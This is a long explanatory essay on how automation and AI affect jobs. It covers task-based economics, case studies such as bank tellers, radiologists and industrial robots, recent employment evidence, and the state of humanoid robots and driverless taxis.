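Driverless cars show how long the third process can take. Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and nearly 40 years later driverless cars are still a tiny share of the cars in San Francisco. When a reader suggested that the cycles are getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always believe their own time is different.

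He may be underestimating how fast software can spread when its users are keen. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of AI agents rose 62% in one month, to $2,400 at list prices. But a company that makes AI will adopt it more readily than almost any other organization, and a hospital or a tax office will take longer.

Even if all four time scales are right, only the first bears on when someone could build human-level AI. The other long delays in Brooks's table begin after the invention exists. To get from 2026 to 2200 on the first scale alone, researchers would need to develop about nine new ideas one after another, each taking 20 years, or three in a row as slow as neural networks. This could happen, but Brooks gives no reason to think that so many ideas are missing or that people must find them one at a time.

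In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will be deployed slowly, but they do not expect invention to be slow. They argue that how fast society changes will depend more on the speed of human and organisational change than on progress in AI's abilities. For example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask how regulators could make the trials faster and more efficient, rather than accepting the delay.

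They hold this view even though they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. They take the possibility of recursive self-improvement seriously, but they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers they had AI agents write. An earlier essay by two of the three, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were nothing like a new species. Their argument is about how quickly society will adopt AI, so people are wrong to quote it as evidence that human-level AI will take a long time to invent.

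People can easily mistake a technology that nobody uses for one that doesn't work. If a hospital still schedules its nurses on paper in 2040, that may be because no machine can do it, or because the software failed an audit, the union objected or the hospital spent its budget on a new roof. Only the first reason bears on what AI can do. To find out whether that is the reason, someone has to test the machine on the task.

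Slow deployment can delay invention when a machine can learn a skill only on the job. A robot can't learn to bathe frail patients from text, and simulations may not be realistic enough. If care homes wait 20 years to let such robots in, the robots' training may also start 20 years late. Research on AI itself doesn't face this delay, because the companies that build the machines are also the first to use them.

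## Why does automation rarely replace workers one for one?

People who doubt one-for-one replacement can point to more than two centuries of automation, in which a machine usually took over part of what many people did. Whether those people kept their jobs depended on what else they did and on how much more customers bought once the product became cheaper.

### Tasks and jobs

Economists usually analyse automation with the task model, which Autor, Acemoglu and Restrepo did much to develop. Making anything takes many tasks, and an employer gives each one to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply. If a worker costs $w$ an hour and completes $a$ units of the task in that time, while a machine costs $r$ and completes $b$, the machine takes over when

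$$\frac{r}{b}<\frac{w}{a}.$$

Suppose a clerk earns 30 dollars an hour and can enter ten invoices or settle two disputed bills in that time. Each invoice then costs the employer 3 dollars and each dispute 15 dollars. Software might enter an invoice for 10 cents but handle disputes so badly that each one costs 40 dollars in lost customers. The employer gives the invoices to the software and leaves the disputes with the clerk.

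Automation has two opposite effects on the demand for labour. Each unit of output needs less human work, which economists call the displacement effect. But output also becomes cheaper, so customers buy more of it, and the firm needs more of the work that people still do. Over time, new technology also creates tasks that nobody did before, such as checking the software's output for errors. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect and show that in their model it always raises the demand for labour.

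Autor, Salomons and Seegmiller (2021), in *New Frontiers*, linked eight decades of new job titles to American census records and estimated that most current employment is in kinds of work added since 1940. But new tasks may not appear fast enough, or suit the people who need them. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that over the three decades before their study, the displacement of workers by automation had sped up, especially in manufacturing, while their reinstatement through new tasks had weakened. New work was mostly in middle-paid factory and office jobs in the decades after the Second World War, but since 1980 it has been mostly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services.

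Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, used gardeners to explain why automating a task seldom eliminates the whole job. According to Stanford GSB's *Our Misplaced Fear of Job-Stealing Robots* (2019), he said that machines can easily mow and water a lawn, but pruning roses and dealing with pests are too difficult or expensive to automate. Suppose a firm employs ten gardeners who each spend 40% of their time mowing and watering. If machines take over both, six gardeners' worth of work remains. The firm can dismiss four people, or keep all ten and look after more gardens.

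Whether a machine replaces a worker depends heavily on how much of the job it does. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast telephone operators with academic economists. Automatic switching did most of what an operator did, and demand for operators collapsed. A tool that files an economist's expense reports frees time for research and might raise the demand for economists.

### How much more will customers buy?

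The size of the productivity effect depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. With a constant elasticity $\varepsilon$, a fall in price from $P_0$ to $P_1$ multiplies the quantity sold by $(P_1/P_0)^{-\varepsilon}$. Suppose that automation cuts the labour in each unit of output to 30% of what it was and halves the price. Employment as a share of its old level is then

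$$0.3\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^{-\varepsilon}=0.3\times2^{\varepsilon}.$$

| Elasticity | Quantity sold | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141% | 42% |
| 1 | 200% | 60% |
| 1.74 | 333% | 100% |
| 2 | 400% | 120% |

The same machine therefore destroys more than half the jobs in one industry and increases them by a fifth in another. Engineers can't tell which will happen by studying the machine. Jobs may also move to other industries. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5, customers buy 41% more when the price halves, so they spend 29% less on the product and can spend the difference on something else that people make.

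Elasticity of demand can fall as a market grows. Bessen found that in the 19th century machines removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weavers in the United States quadrupled between 1830 and 1900. Cloth had been so expensive that many people owned only one set of clothes, and they bought much more when the price fell. Once people had enough clothes, further price cuts added few sales, and better looms began to reduce the number of weavers. So an industry that has hired through decades of automation may not keep doing so.

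### Elevator operators, bank tellers and radiologists

According to Charter, Bessen also examined which of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 American census had disappeared by 2010, and why. He could attribute only one disappearance largely to automation, that of the elevator operator. According to Fox News, another 32 occupations disappeared because demand for them fell, and five because their technology became obsolete. The World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017) gives boarding-house keepers as an example of the first group and telegraph operators as an example of the second.

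Even elevator operators weren't replaced quickly or completely. Automatic elevators existed by 1900, but Americans took about five decades to feel comfortable in them. Passengers now press the buttons themselves, and Varian points out that receptionists and security guards took over other parts of the job, such as greeting visitors and directing them to the right office.

Bessen's finding is a weak test of whether automation eliminates jobs, because an occupation survives in his count as long as anyone still does it. The United States had more than 300,000 telephone operators in 1950 and has only a few thousand now. Farming's share of American employment fell from 41% in 1900 to 2% in 2000, according to Autor's 2015 paper, yet "farmer" is still an occupation. The count supports the claim that machines seldom take over every task in a job, but it doesn't show that the people who held those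 jobs kept them.

Bank tellers are the best-known case of an occupation that grew alongside the machine meant to replace it. Autor, drawing on Bessen's research, reports that the number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010. The number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. With cash machines, a branch needed about a third fewer tellers and was cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and had the tellers sell loans and other services. Looser regulation also encouraged banks to open branches. In cities the number of branches rose by more than 40%. Multiplying the remaining share of tellers per branch by the growth in branches gives $0.65\times1.4\approx0.91$, so the new branches made up for most of the lost teller jobs there but perhaps not all.

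After 2010 the number of bank tellers fell, reaching roughly 350,000 by 2023. Cash machines had taken over one of a teller's tasks, but people still had reasons to visit a branch. Online and mobile banking removed many of those reasons, and banks closed branches. Phone apps made branches less necessary, which displaced tellers even though the apps don't imitate them.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals are still short of radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress in 2025 that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year, and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. The New York Times reported the same year that the Mayo Clinic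 employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been thinking only of image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Hundreds of AI products for reading scans had reached the American market by then, so a lack of software can't explain the shortage. Part of the explanation is that radiologists do much else. A 2012 study at three hospitals, which Mousa cites, found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising scans, teaching, and talking to patients and other doctors. Even if software reduced the time for interpretation to zero, each radiologist could handle only

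$$\frac{1}{1-0.36}\approx1.56$$

times as many cases, and the hospital would need as many radiologists as before if doctors ordered 56% more scans. Hospitals also want a doctor to take legal responsibility for each diagnosis. None of this makes the job permanent. If software could issue reports on its own, and regulators and insurers accepted them, radiologists might follow the tellers.

### One robot, several jobs

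Industrial robots provide better evidence than single occupations, because economists can compare places that got many robots with places that got few. A simple comparison would mislead if factories bought robots in towns that were already losing jobs for other reasons. To avoid this problem, Acemoglu and Restrepo measured in *Robots and Jobs* how fast robots spread in each of 19 industries, then estimated each area's exposure from how many of its people had worked in those industries beforehand. They used the spread of robots in Europe to separate advances in the technology from other changes affecting American manufacturers. The study covered 722 commuting zones, local areas within which people travel to work, according to MIT Sloan.

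One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%, Acemoglu and Restrepo found. Before 1990 employment in the most exposed areas had followed the same trend as elsewhere, which makes it less likely that those areas were declining anyway. The national figure of about 3.3 jobs lost per robot follows from the first result. If about 60% of the adult population works, a thousand workers belong to a population of about 1,670, and

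$$0.002\times1{,}670\approx3.3.$$

MIT Sloan estimates that robots have eliminated about 400,000 American jobs. That is a serious loss for the towns affected, but it is less than 0.3% of national employment. The loss per robot is larger locally than nationally because some of the gains from cheaper goods go to customers elsewhere.

A robot can displace several people without copying any of them, just as an excavator does the work of dozens of people with shovels. A welding robot in a car plant can work all three shifts, so it may do the welds that three people used to share, though it can't fetch a part that has rolled under a bench. When the welders lose their wages, the local café may lose a waiter too, and the study also counts that job. A hotel in Nagasaki tried to copy its staff with robot receptionists and room attendants, but had to stop using the robots because they did the work badly,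 according to Stanford GSB.

The American result does not hold everywhere. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues studied Germany, which had many more robots per worker than the United States. They estimated that each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs between 1994 and 2014, but that new service jobs fully offset the loss. Most workers in the affected plants kept their jobs, often with different tasks. The decline in manufacturing jobs came instead from fewer openings for young people.

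Robots can increase employment at the firms that adopt them while reducing it at competing firms. Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo examined 55,390 French manufacturers, of which 598 adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. The adopters hired more people than similar firms did. Michael Koch and colleagues found that Spanish firms that adopted robots increased employment by about 10%. But competitors lost jobs in both countries, and in France overall employment fell in the industries that adopted more robots.

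Both findings can be true because demand for one firm's product can be more elastic than demand for the whole industry's output. A firm that cuts its price takes customers from its rivals, so demand for its product may have an elasticity of 2 even if the industry's is 0.5. In the earlier example, the firm that automated would then employ a fifth more people while the industry as a whole needed fewer. A manager who says that automation created jobs at the company may be right, but the lost jobs may have been at a rival that closed.

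### Why one remaining step can save a job

The gardeners' tasks were separable, because a badly pruned rose doesn't spoil the lawn. In many jobs one bad step ruins everything. Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat. The economist Michael Kremer built a model of such work in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In an O-ring job the qualities of the tasks multiply:

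$$Q=q_1\times q_2\times\cdots\times q_n.$$

If any $q$ is close to zero, so is the result, however good the rest is.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker who hands one task to a machine has more time for the others. In a simple version of their model, a worker divides a 40-hour week equally among four tasks, and the quality of each equals the hours spent on it. The result is worth $10^4=10{,}000$. Now a machine takes over one task and does it exactly as well as the worker did. The worker has about 13.3 hours for each of the other three, and the result is worth

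$$10\times13.3^3\approx23{,}700.$$

The machine would be worth using even if it did its task only about 42% as well as the worker had. If machines take over three tasks at the original quality, the worker spends all 40 hours on the last one, and the result is worth $10^3\times40=40{,}000$. To take over that task without lowering that value, a machine would have to do it four times as well as the worker did at the start.

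So the first tasks are easy to automate, and the last becomes harder to automate as the others are handed over. Gans and Goldfarb find that partial automation can increase a worker's income because this last task also becomes more valuable. They conclude that when tasks depend on one another, "exposure indices", which average how easily AI could do each of a job's tasks, overstate how many people will lose their jobs. The outcome depends on which tasks remain and what workers do with the time they gain.

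The model is less reassuring for workers than it may seem, because it assumes that more time keeps improving the work. A proofreader who gets 40 hours for a pamphlet instead of ten will probably not find four times as many mistakes. An employer would then rather have one person do the last step of four jobs and dismiss the other three workers, so a step that still needs a person guarantees that somebody stays employed, but not everybody.

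Change can also be sudden in an O-ring job. Gans and Goldfarb show that an employer may do best to automate several tasks at once, so machines may improve for years without changing the job, and then a whole group of tasks may be automated together. Once a machine can do the last step, the person who did it has nothing left to do. A decade without automation is therefore weaker evidence that an O-ring job is safe than it would be for a job whose tasks disappear gradually.

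The order of the steps matters too, because passing work between a person and an AI takes effort. Two jobs might each have ten steps, five of which an AI can do. If those five come in a row in the first job, a person can hand over the work once and check it once. If they alternate with steps that only a person can do in the second, there are five handovers and five checks, and it may be quicker to do everything by hand. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) found, in data on how people use AI, that the steps AI carries out tend to come in chains, and that AI does less of a job when the steps suited to it are far apart.

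### AI and employment so far

Most of this history concerns machines that did one thing well. Language models can attempt parts of almost any office job, so the past might be a poor guide to their effect. The best recent US evidence comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed a fixed set of companies with 3.5 to 5 million employees until June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up.

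They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment across these companies rose by about 6% after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse in exposed occupations than in others. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Since

$$\frac{0.89}{1.10}\approx0.81,$$

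young people's employment in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The same gap was 15% a year earlier. Older workers in the same occupations show nothing comparable.

The gap opened mainly because companies hired fewer young people; increased dismissals contributed little, if anything. A bank that used to hire ten graduates a year might now hire eight, without installing a machine in place of each of the other two. Employment fell mainly where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace the written knowledge graduates bring from university more easily than the tacit knowledge older colleagues have gained at work. In their data, experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge.

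It is less clear whether AI caused the gap. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. National surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll records. According to Search Engine Journal's *The Junior Hiring Gap Your 2027 Marketing Budget Should Name* (2026), the estimate falls by about half when the economists compare occupations with similar levels of education, and is then only weakly significant. That might mean something else has hurt graduates, or that AI hurts them because it does graduate work. Higher interest rates, which hurt technology companies badly from 2022, are another possible cause. The same economists reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that rates don't explain why the fall is so much larger among beginners, and the gap has kept growing long after rates peaked.

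A study of American graduates supports the same conclusion. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) scored each university subject by how exposed to AI the jobs are that its recent graduates used to take. The scores use data from before AI spread, so students who changed their plans in response to it can't distort them. According to the Census Bureau's summary, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13% for new graduates in the most exposed subjects. Part of the earnings loss came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying industries, so many of them were working, but in worse jobs than they had trained for.

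The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Denmark, where economists could see which workplaces had adopted AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared the earnings and hours of people who used chatbots and people who didn't, before and after chatbots arrived. The average effect on both was close to zero, and they could rule out average effects larger than 2%.

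Young people's employment in exposed jobs also fell in Denmark, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that the decline was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that did not. This suggests that chatbots weren't doing the beginners' work, though AI may still have reduced hiring if companies expected it to take over soon, whether or not they had adopted it. The study shows that two years of chatbots had hardly any effect on pay and hours, but its records end in December 2024, when AI agents could do far less than they can now, so it doesn't measure the effects of the systems of 2026.

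The content of people's work in Denmark did change, much as the task model predicts. Among chatbot users, 85% spent the time they saved on other tasks at work. About 17% of users at workplaces that promoted AI had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI's output or writing rules for its use, compared with 8% elsewhere. Similarly, an earlier study by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, looked at nearly 100 cases in which manufacturers and financial firms introduced AI, and found that jobs were reorganised more often than they were lost.

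A newer study, *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, September 2026), may reconcile some of the American and Danish results. It uses 154 million employment records from 41 countries. To separate the effect of AI from other differences between companies, it compares the foreign branches of companies that adopted AI with similar branches of other companies. The share of junior staff fell at the adopters' branches, but mainly because the number of senior staff grew. If a branch with 50 juniors and 50 seniors hires ten more seniors, the junior share drops from 50% to about 45% and nobody loses a job. A falling junior share therefore doesn't by itself show that AI is displacing beginners, although the American payroll data do show a fall in their numbers.

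Employers report small effects. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment at their firms over the past three years. The executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, published in December 2026, also finds no widespread displacement in its surveys of employers and workers. Sostav's *ИИ пока не приводит к массовым увольнениям*, a Russian account of the results, reports that 39% of employers using AI had added staff in the past year and 11% had cut staff, while 12% of employers not using AI had also cut staff. Companies that adopt AI may be growing for other reasons, so their headcounts alone can't establish its effect on employment, as the studies of robots show. Of the firms that cut staff because of AI,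 38% stopped hiring, 28% dismissed people and 31% did both.

Announced layoffs are a poor measure of how many workers AI replaces. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 job cuts that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off or dismiss well over 1.5 million people a month in total. Some companies may have exaggerated AI's role, because blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting to poor sales. The count also leaves out people whom companies never hired, so it may be too low. Monthly figures vary widely. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, recorded 1,265 such cuts in October 2026 and 20,992 in November.

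Goldman Sachs also estimates that AI removes about 25,000 American jobs a month by doing people's tasks and adds about 9,000 by making workers more productive, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). The net loss of 16,000 a month is about 190,000 a year, or 0.1% of all jobs. This is too small to see in national totals, so it is compatible with the Yale Budget Lab's October finding of no clear link between AI use and employment, described in EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). In the same article, Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that about ten people with AI could do much of the council's analytical work. If he is right, AI would displace most of the analysts without completely replacing any one of them.

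Replacement comes closest to one for one when employers already buy tasks separately. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) studied companies that paid freelancers through online marketplaces, the kind of work that the Remote Labor Index tests, and found that they cut this spending as they bought AI services. The AI cost 20 to 25 times less than the labour it replaced. When a company pays a freelancer only to write product descriptions, it has no other duties to reassign, so the freelancer loses the whole contract once software writes the descriptions well enough. But the study notes that its results concern individual firms and don't show that total demand for labour will fall.

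For salaried staff, losing simple tasks can do damage that takes years to appear. *Three Essays on Artificial Intelligence and Work in the U.S* (2026), a RAND dissertation, includes interviews about medical coders, the hospital staff who turn doctors' notes into standard billing codes. AI now does many of the simpler cases, which new coders used to learn on, and leaves the difficult ones to experienced coders. A hospital can automate the simple cases without dismissing anyone, then find in ten years that its experts are retiring and it has trained too few people to replace them.

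## Can a robot take over a whole manual job?

Medical coders and economists work at screens, where a language model can access almost everything they handle. Cooks, cleaners and hospital porters have to move things, which has proved much harder for machines. People usually imagine such a job being taken over by a humanoid robot that walks in and picks up the same tools.

### Why easy things are hard for machines

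The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to get computers to match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This contrast is called Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from the robotics AI company Physical Intelligence, gives more recent examples. The computer that won a game against the world chess champion in 1996 needed a person to move its pieces, and language models that solve olympiad mathematics can't write their answers down with a pencil.

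Moravec argued that people are very good at moving and grasping things because of evolution. Animals have done both for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did them badly tended to die. Abstract reasoning is far more recent, and people find it an effort. They assume that whatever takes no effort must be simple. Physical Intelligence adds that moving and grasping are hard to program because they rely on tacit knowledge.

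Evolution may explain why people misjudge which tasks are hard, but it is a poor guide to which ones machines will learn. Animals evolved sight at about the same time as movement, yet neural networks have been good at recognising objects in photographs since 2012. The web had millions of photographs for them to learn from, but hardly any records of how hard a hand squeezes a sponge. The robotics company Physical Intelligence treats Moravec's paradox as a shortage of data. If that is right, companies can overcome it by collecting the right kind.

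### Does a robot need a sense of touch?

In the September 2025 essay *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, Brooks says it is "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do manual work as well as people, and more cheaply, at any time within decades. He thinks developers are collecting the wrong kind of data to train them.

His main evidence concerns touch. Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it, which took her seven seconds. After an anaesthetic had numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long, though she could still see and could feel the forces in her muscles. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some detect the faint vibration of an object starting to slip.

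A film of someone turning a key shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or what resistance they meet. When Brooks wrote, the robot makers Figure and Tesla were planning to train their humanoids on such films. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech and pictures partly because engineers had already worked out how to capture the right signal. Telephone engineers, for example, had spent decades finding out which parts of a voice a listener needs to hear. Nobody has comparable methods for recording touch and playing it back.

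Brooks runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the question. But he also pointed his readers to a test that anyone could check, a set of 15 chores chosen by his colleague Benjie Holson. Any eight-year-old can do the chores, which include spreading peanut butter and using a key. Holson expected robots to need a year or more for the hardest ones. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months, using cameras and no force sensors. Holson thinks a camera near the fingers lets the robot judge force by sight, such as by how bread squashes under a knife.

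That is good evidence that cameras can be enough, at least for chores like these, but it doesn't show that robots can learn the chores from videos of people. Physical Intelligence's staff steered the robots through each chore by remote control, often for several hours, so the training data recorded the movements the robot had to make. The data from earlier tasks mattered even more. An ordinary vision-and-language model that the company trained on the same demonstrations completed none of the chores.

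The robots were also unreliable, with an average success rate of 52%. Holson warns that a different table, different lighting or another sock might make them fail, and that each step towards handling such changes seems to need about ten times as much data. Even so, he now thinks useful home robots are at least six years away, down from his earlier estimate of at least 15.

Developers have begun to give robots a sense of touch. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* describes a Figure humanoid with cameras in its palms and fingertip sensors that respond to a force of three grams. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) says that Google DeepMind trained its newest robot model partly on 5,000 hours of touch data. Cameras don't help with some tasks, such as Brooks's example of reaching into a bag without looking and pulling out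 the right object. Holson says nobody yet knows how robots will do that.

Brooks's other objection is that large walking robots are dangerous. People walk on springy legs that store energy in the tendons and release it at the next step. Current humanoids are stiff, and stay upright by making fast corrections with powerful motors. If one falls anyway, its metal legs may lash out with that energy. Small humanoids seem harmless, but a robot twice as tall with the same proportions has

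$$2^3=8$$

times the mass, and Brooks estimates that its motors must put in at least eight times as much energy. A simple topple is worse still, because the weight also falls twice as far, which releases 16 times as much. He advises people to stay three metres away from any full-size robot that is walking. A care assistant who helps a frail man out of bed can't do that job from three metres away.

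Holson shares this worry and prefers a robot with arms on a wheeled base, which stays upright when it loses power. A wheeled robot can't climb stairs, but many hospitals and warehouses have lifts.

### A human shape or a special machine?

One argument for human-shaped robots is that they can use the buildings and tools that people already have. Apptronik, an American robot company, makes a humanoid called Apollo, which is 1.73 metres tall and weighs 72 kilograms. According to SMARTmania's *Mercedes ve výrobě experimentuje s humanoidními roboty*, a Czech article from 2025, Apollo can use ordinary doors, tables and shelves, so Mercedes-Benz doesn't have to rebuild its factory halls. Another argument is mass production. Figure's chief executive contrasts millions of kinds of robot, each with its own task, with one humanoid that performs millions of tasks. A factory could make a single design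 cheaply in huge numbers, and every software improvement would help every customer.

Supporters also expect humanoids to learn more easily from people. A humanoid sees the work from the same height as a person and has similar joints, so Figure hopes its robots can copy people directly from video. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that its models start to transfer skills from human video as they get larger. But its robots have simple grippers, so learning from people may not require a humanlike body.

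The alternative is to change the work to suit a machine. A dishwasher sprays hot water around a closed box instead of scrubbing each plate under a tap, and manufacturers now make most plates to survive that. People still load it and put the dishes away. Something similar has happened in warehouses. Brooks notes that soft parcels and the suction cups that lift them developed together.

A specialized machine is usually the better choice when the same task comes up thousands of times in one place, because it can be simpler and faster than a humanoid robot. A humanoid makes more sense where there are many tasks and each comes up rarely, such as in a small hotel, where nobody would buy separate machines to change light bulbs and carry suitcases. But such places are also the least predictable, and they are full of people whom a falling robot could injure.

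Robots with human-like hands don't yet have human-like skill. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives Google DeepMind's own results for a model released in July 2026. With a five-fingered hand, the robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, 44% to tie a rubbish bag and 32% to use a dustpan. A different robot with two-fingered grippers succeeded in 74% of attempts at general picking and placing, an easier kind of task. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* acknowledges that no single robot fits every task. Brooks predicts that in 15 years there will be plenty of robots that people call humanoid, but with wheels instead of feet and often grippers instead of hands.

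### Robots in factories, warehouses and laundries

In November 2026 DeepMind announced the next version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, and the results of a pilot on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that a newer Apollo took loose metal brackets out of bins and put them in trays in the order each car on the line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time and corrected some of its own mistakes.

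That is impressive for a humanoid in a real factory, but the announcement gave neither the number of attempts nor the speed. It also matters what counts as one success. If the 96% applies to each bracket, and a tray holds ten, the robot fills only

$$0.96^{10}\approx66\%$$

of the trays without an error. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said that it would be difficult to close the remaining 4%, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. Carolina Parada, who leads its robotics work, said that developers have to choose between high accuracy at particular tasks and the ability to do many. A factory needs the first of these, while the hope of replacing a worker with a single humanoid depends on having both. At Mercedes-Benz the robot did one task, and the idea was to free the technicians for more complicated assembly.

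Some robots with general-purpose software already do paid work. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two companies that use its models. Weave's robots fold customers' clothes at a laundromat in San Francisco, and Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses across the United States. Both companies employ remote staff who take over when a robot gets stuck. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that the laundry robot worked on its own for 92% of the time and that a packing robot handled 165 items an hour. A packing robot reached 96.4% autonomy in one full shift.

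Remote help at that level changes the number of jobs more than it may seem. If a robot needs a person for 3.6% of the time, one operator could in theory look after

$$\frac{1}{0.036}\approx28$$

robots. At 8% the limit is about 12. In practice it would be lower, because two robots sometimes get stuck at once and one of them has to wait.

Weave also sells folding robots for homes, but folding laundry is only one part of a cleaner's job. Figure's humanoid has done more on video, emptying and refilling a dishwasher in four minutes, with 61 actions and no help. The Decoder notes that the dishes were plastic and that Figure didn't say how many attempts it took. Robots like these are still unusual. Epoch AI points out that the large majority of industrial robots follow fixed scripts or are controlled by a person.

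A robot's success in one place is also weak evidence that it will work in another. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a robot that could walk on almost every floor but failed on one very rough carpet, after which its makers bought a lot of carpets.

### Can a language model run a robot?

A developer might use a language model to control a robot, since these models already contain information about everyday objects, such as what a kettle is for. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI systems, reports a test of nine leading models controlling a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. The ten tasks ranged from adding a number on an abacus to loading a washing machine. Each model practised each task five times and kept its notes, then tried it ten times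 in unfamiliar rooms.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Its successes were far from evenly spread. It never failed at the toy piano, the abacus, walking to a goal without disturbing packages, or fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought. Those four tasks account for 40 successes, so in the other six it succeeded in only

$$\frac{61-40}{60}=35\%$$

of its attempts. None of the nine models got a single piece of laundry into the machine, and in 90 attempts between them they put five dishes in the dishwasher rack. Moravec would have recognised the pattern.

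The models' main weakness was grasping. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that whenever a model managed to get a box onto a shelf, it did so by squeezing the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers. In a separate test, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, although the instructions said it was fragile.

The test is better evidence about language models than about robots. A separate controller kept the simulated humanoid balanced, and Anthropic has found that language models still can't control a humanoid without one. However, none of the tested models had been trained specially for the robot, unlike the models at Mercedes-Benz and in the laundry. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that an earlier Astra model astonished roboticists by painting the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap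 robot arm. But the model had to stop for seconds at a time to plan its next movement, which is too slow for most work.

### The driverless taxi

Driverless taxis come closest to replacing a whole manual job, because passengers already travel in them with nobody at the wheel. Driving is also unusually easy to automate for a manual job, because it takes good eyes and quick reactions but hardly any dexterity, since a computer can work the steering and brakes electronically. Drivers also do other tasks, and the table shows who does them now, including the three groups of support workers that Brooks counted at Waymo.

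| What a taxi driver does | Who does it in a driverless taxi |
|---|---|
| Watches the road, steers and brakes | The car |
| Takes payment | An app |
| Answers passengers' questions | Call agents |
| Works out what to do when the road is confusing | The car, sometimes with advice from remote staff |
| Shuts a door that someone left open | Gig workers |
| Cleans and refuels the car | Depot staff |
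| Lifts suitcases | The passenger |

Most of the tasks that people still do for driverless cars need hands, and most take only a few minutes a day, so one gig worker can shut doors for many cars. The operator therefore needs far fewer people than it would need drivers, but no single person or machine does everything a driver did. A car may also replace more than one driver, because it can work all night.

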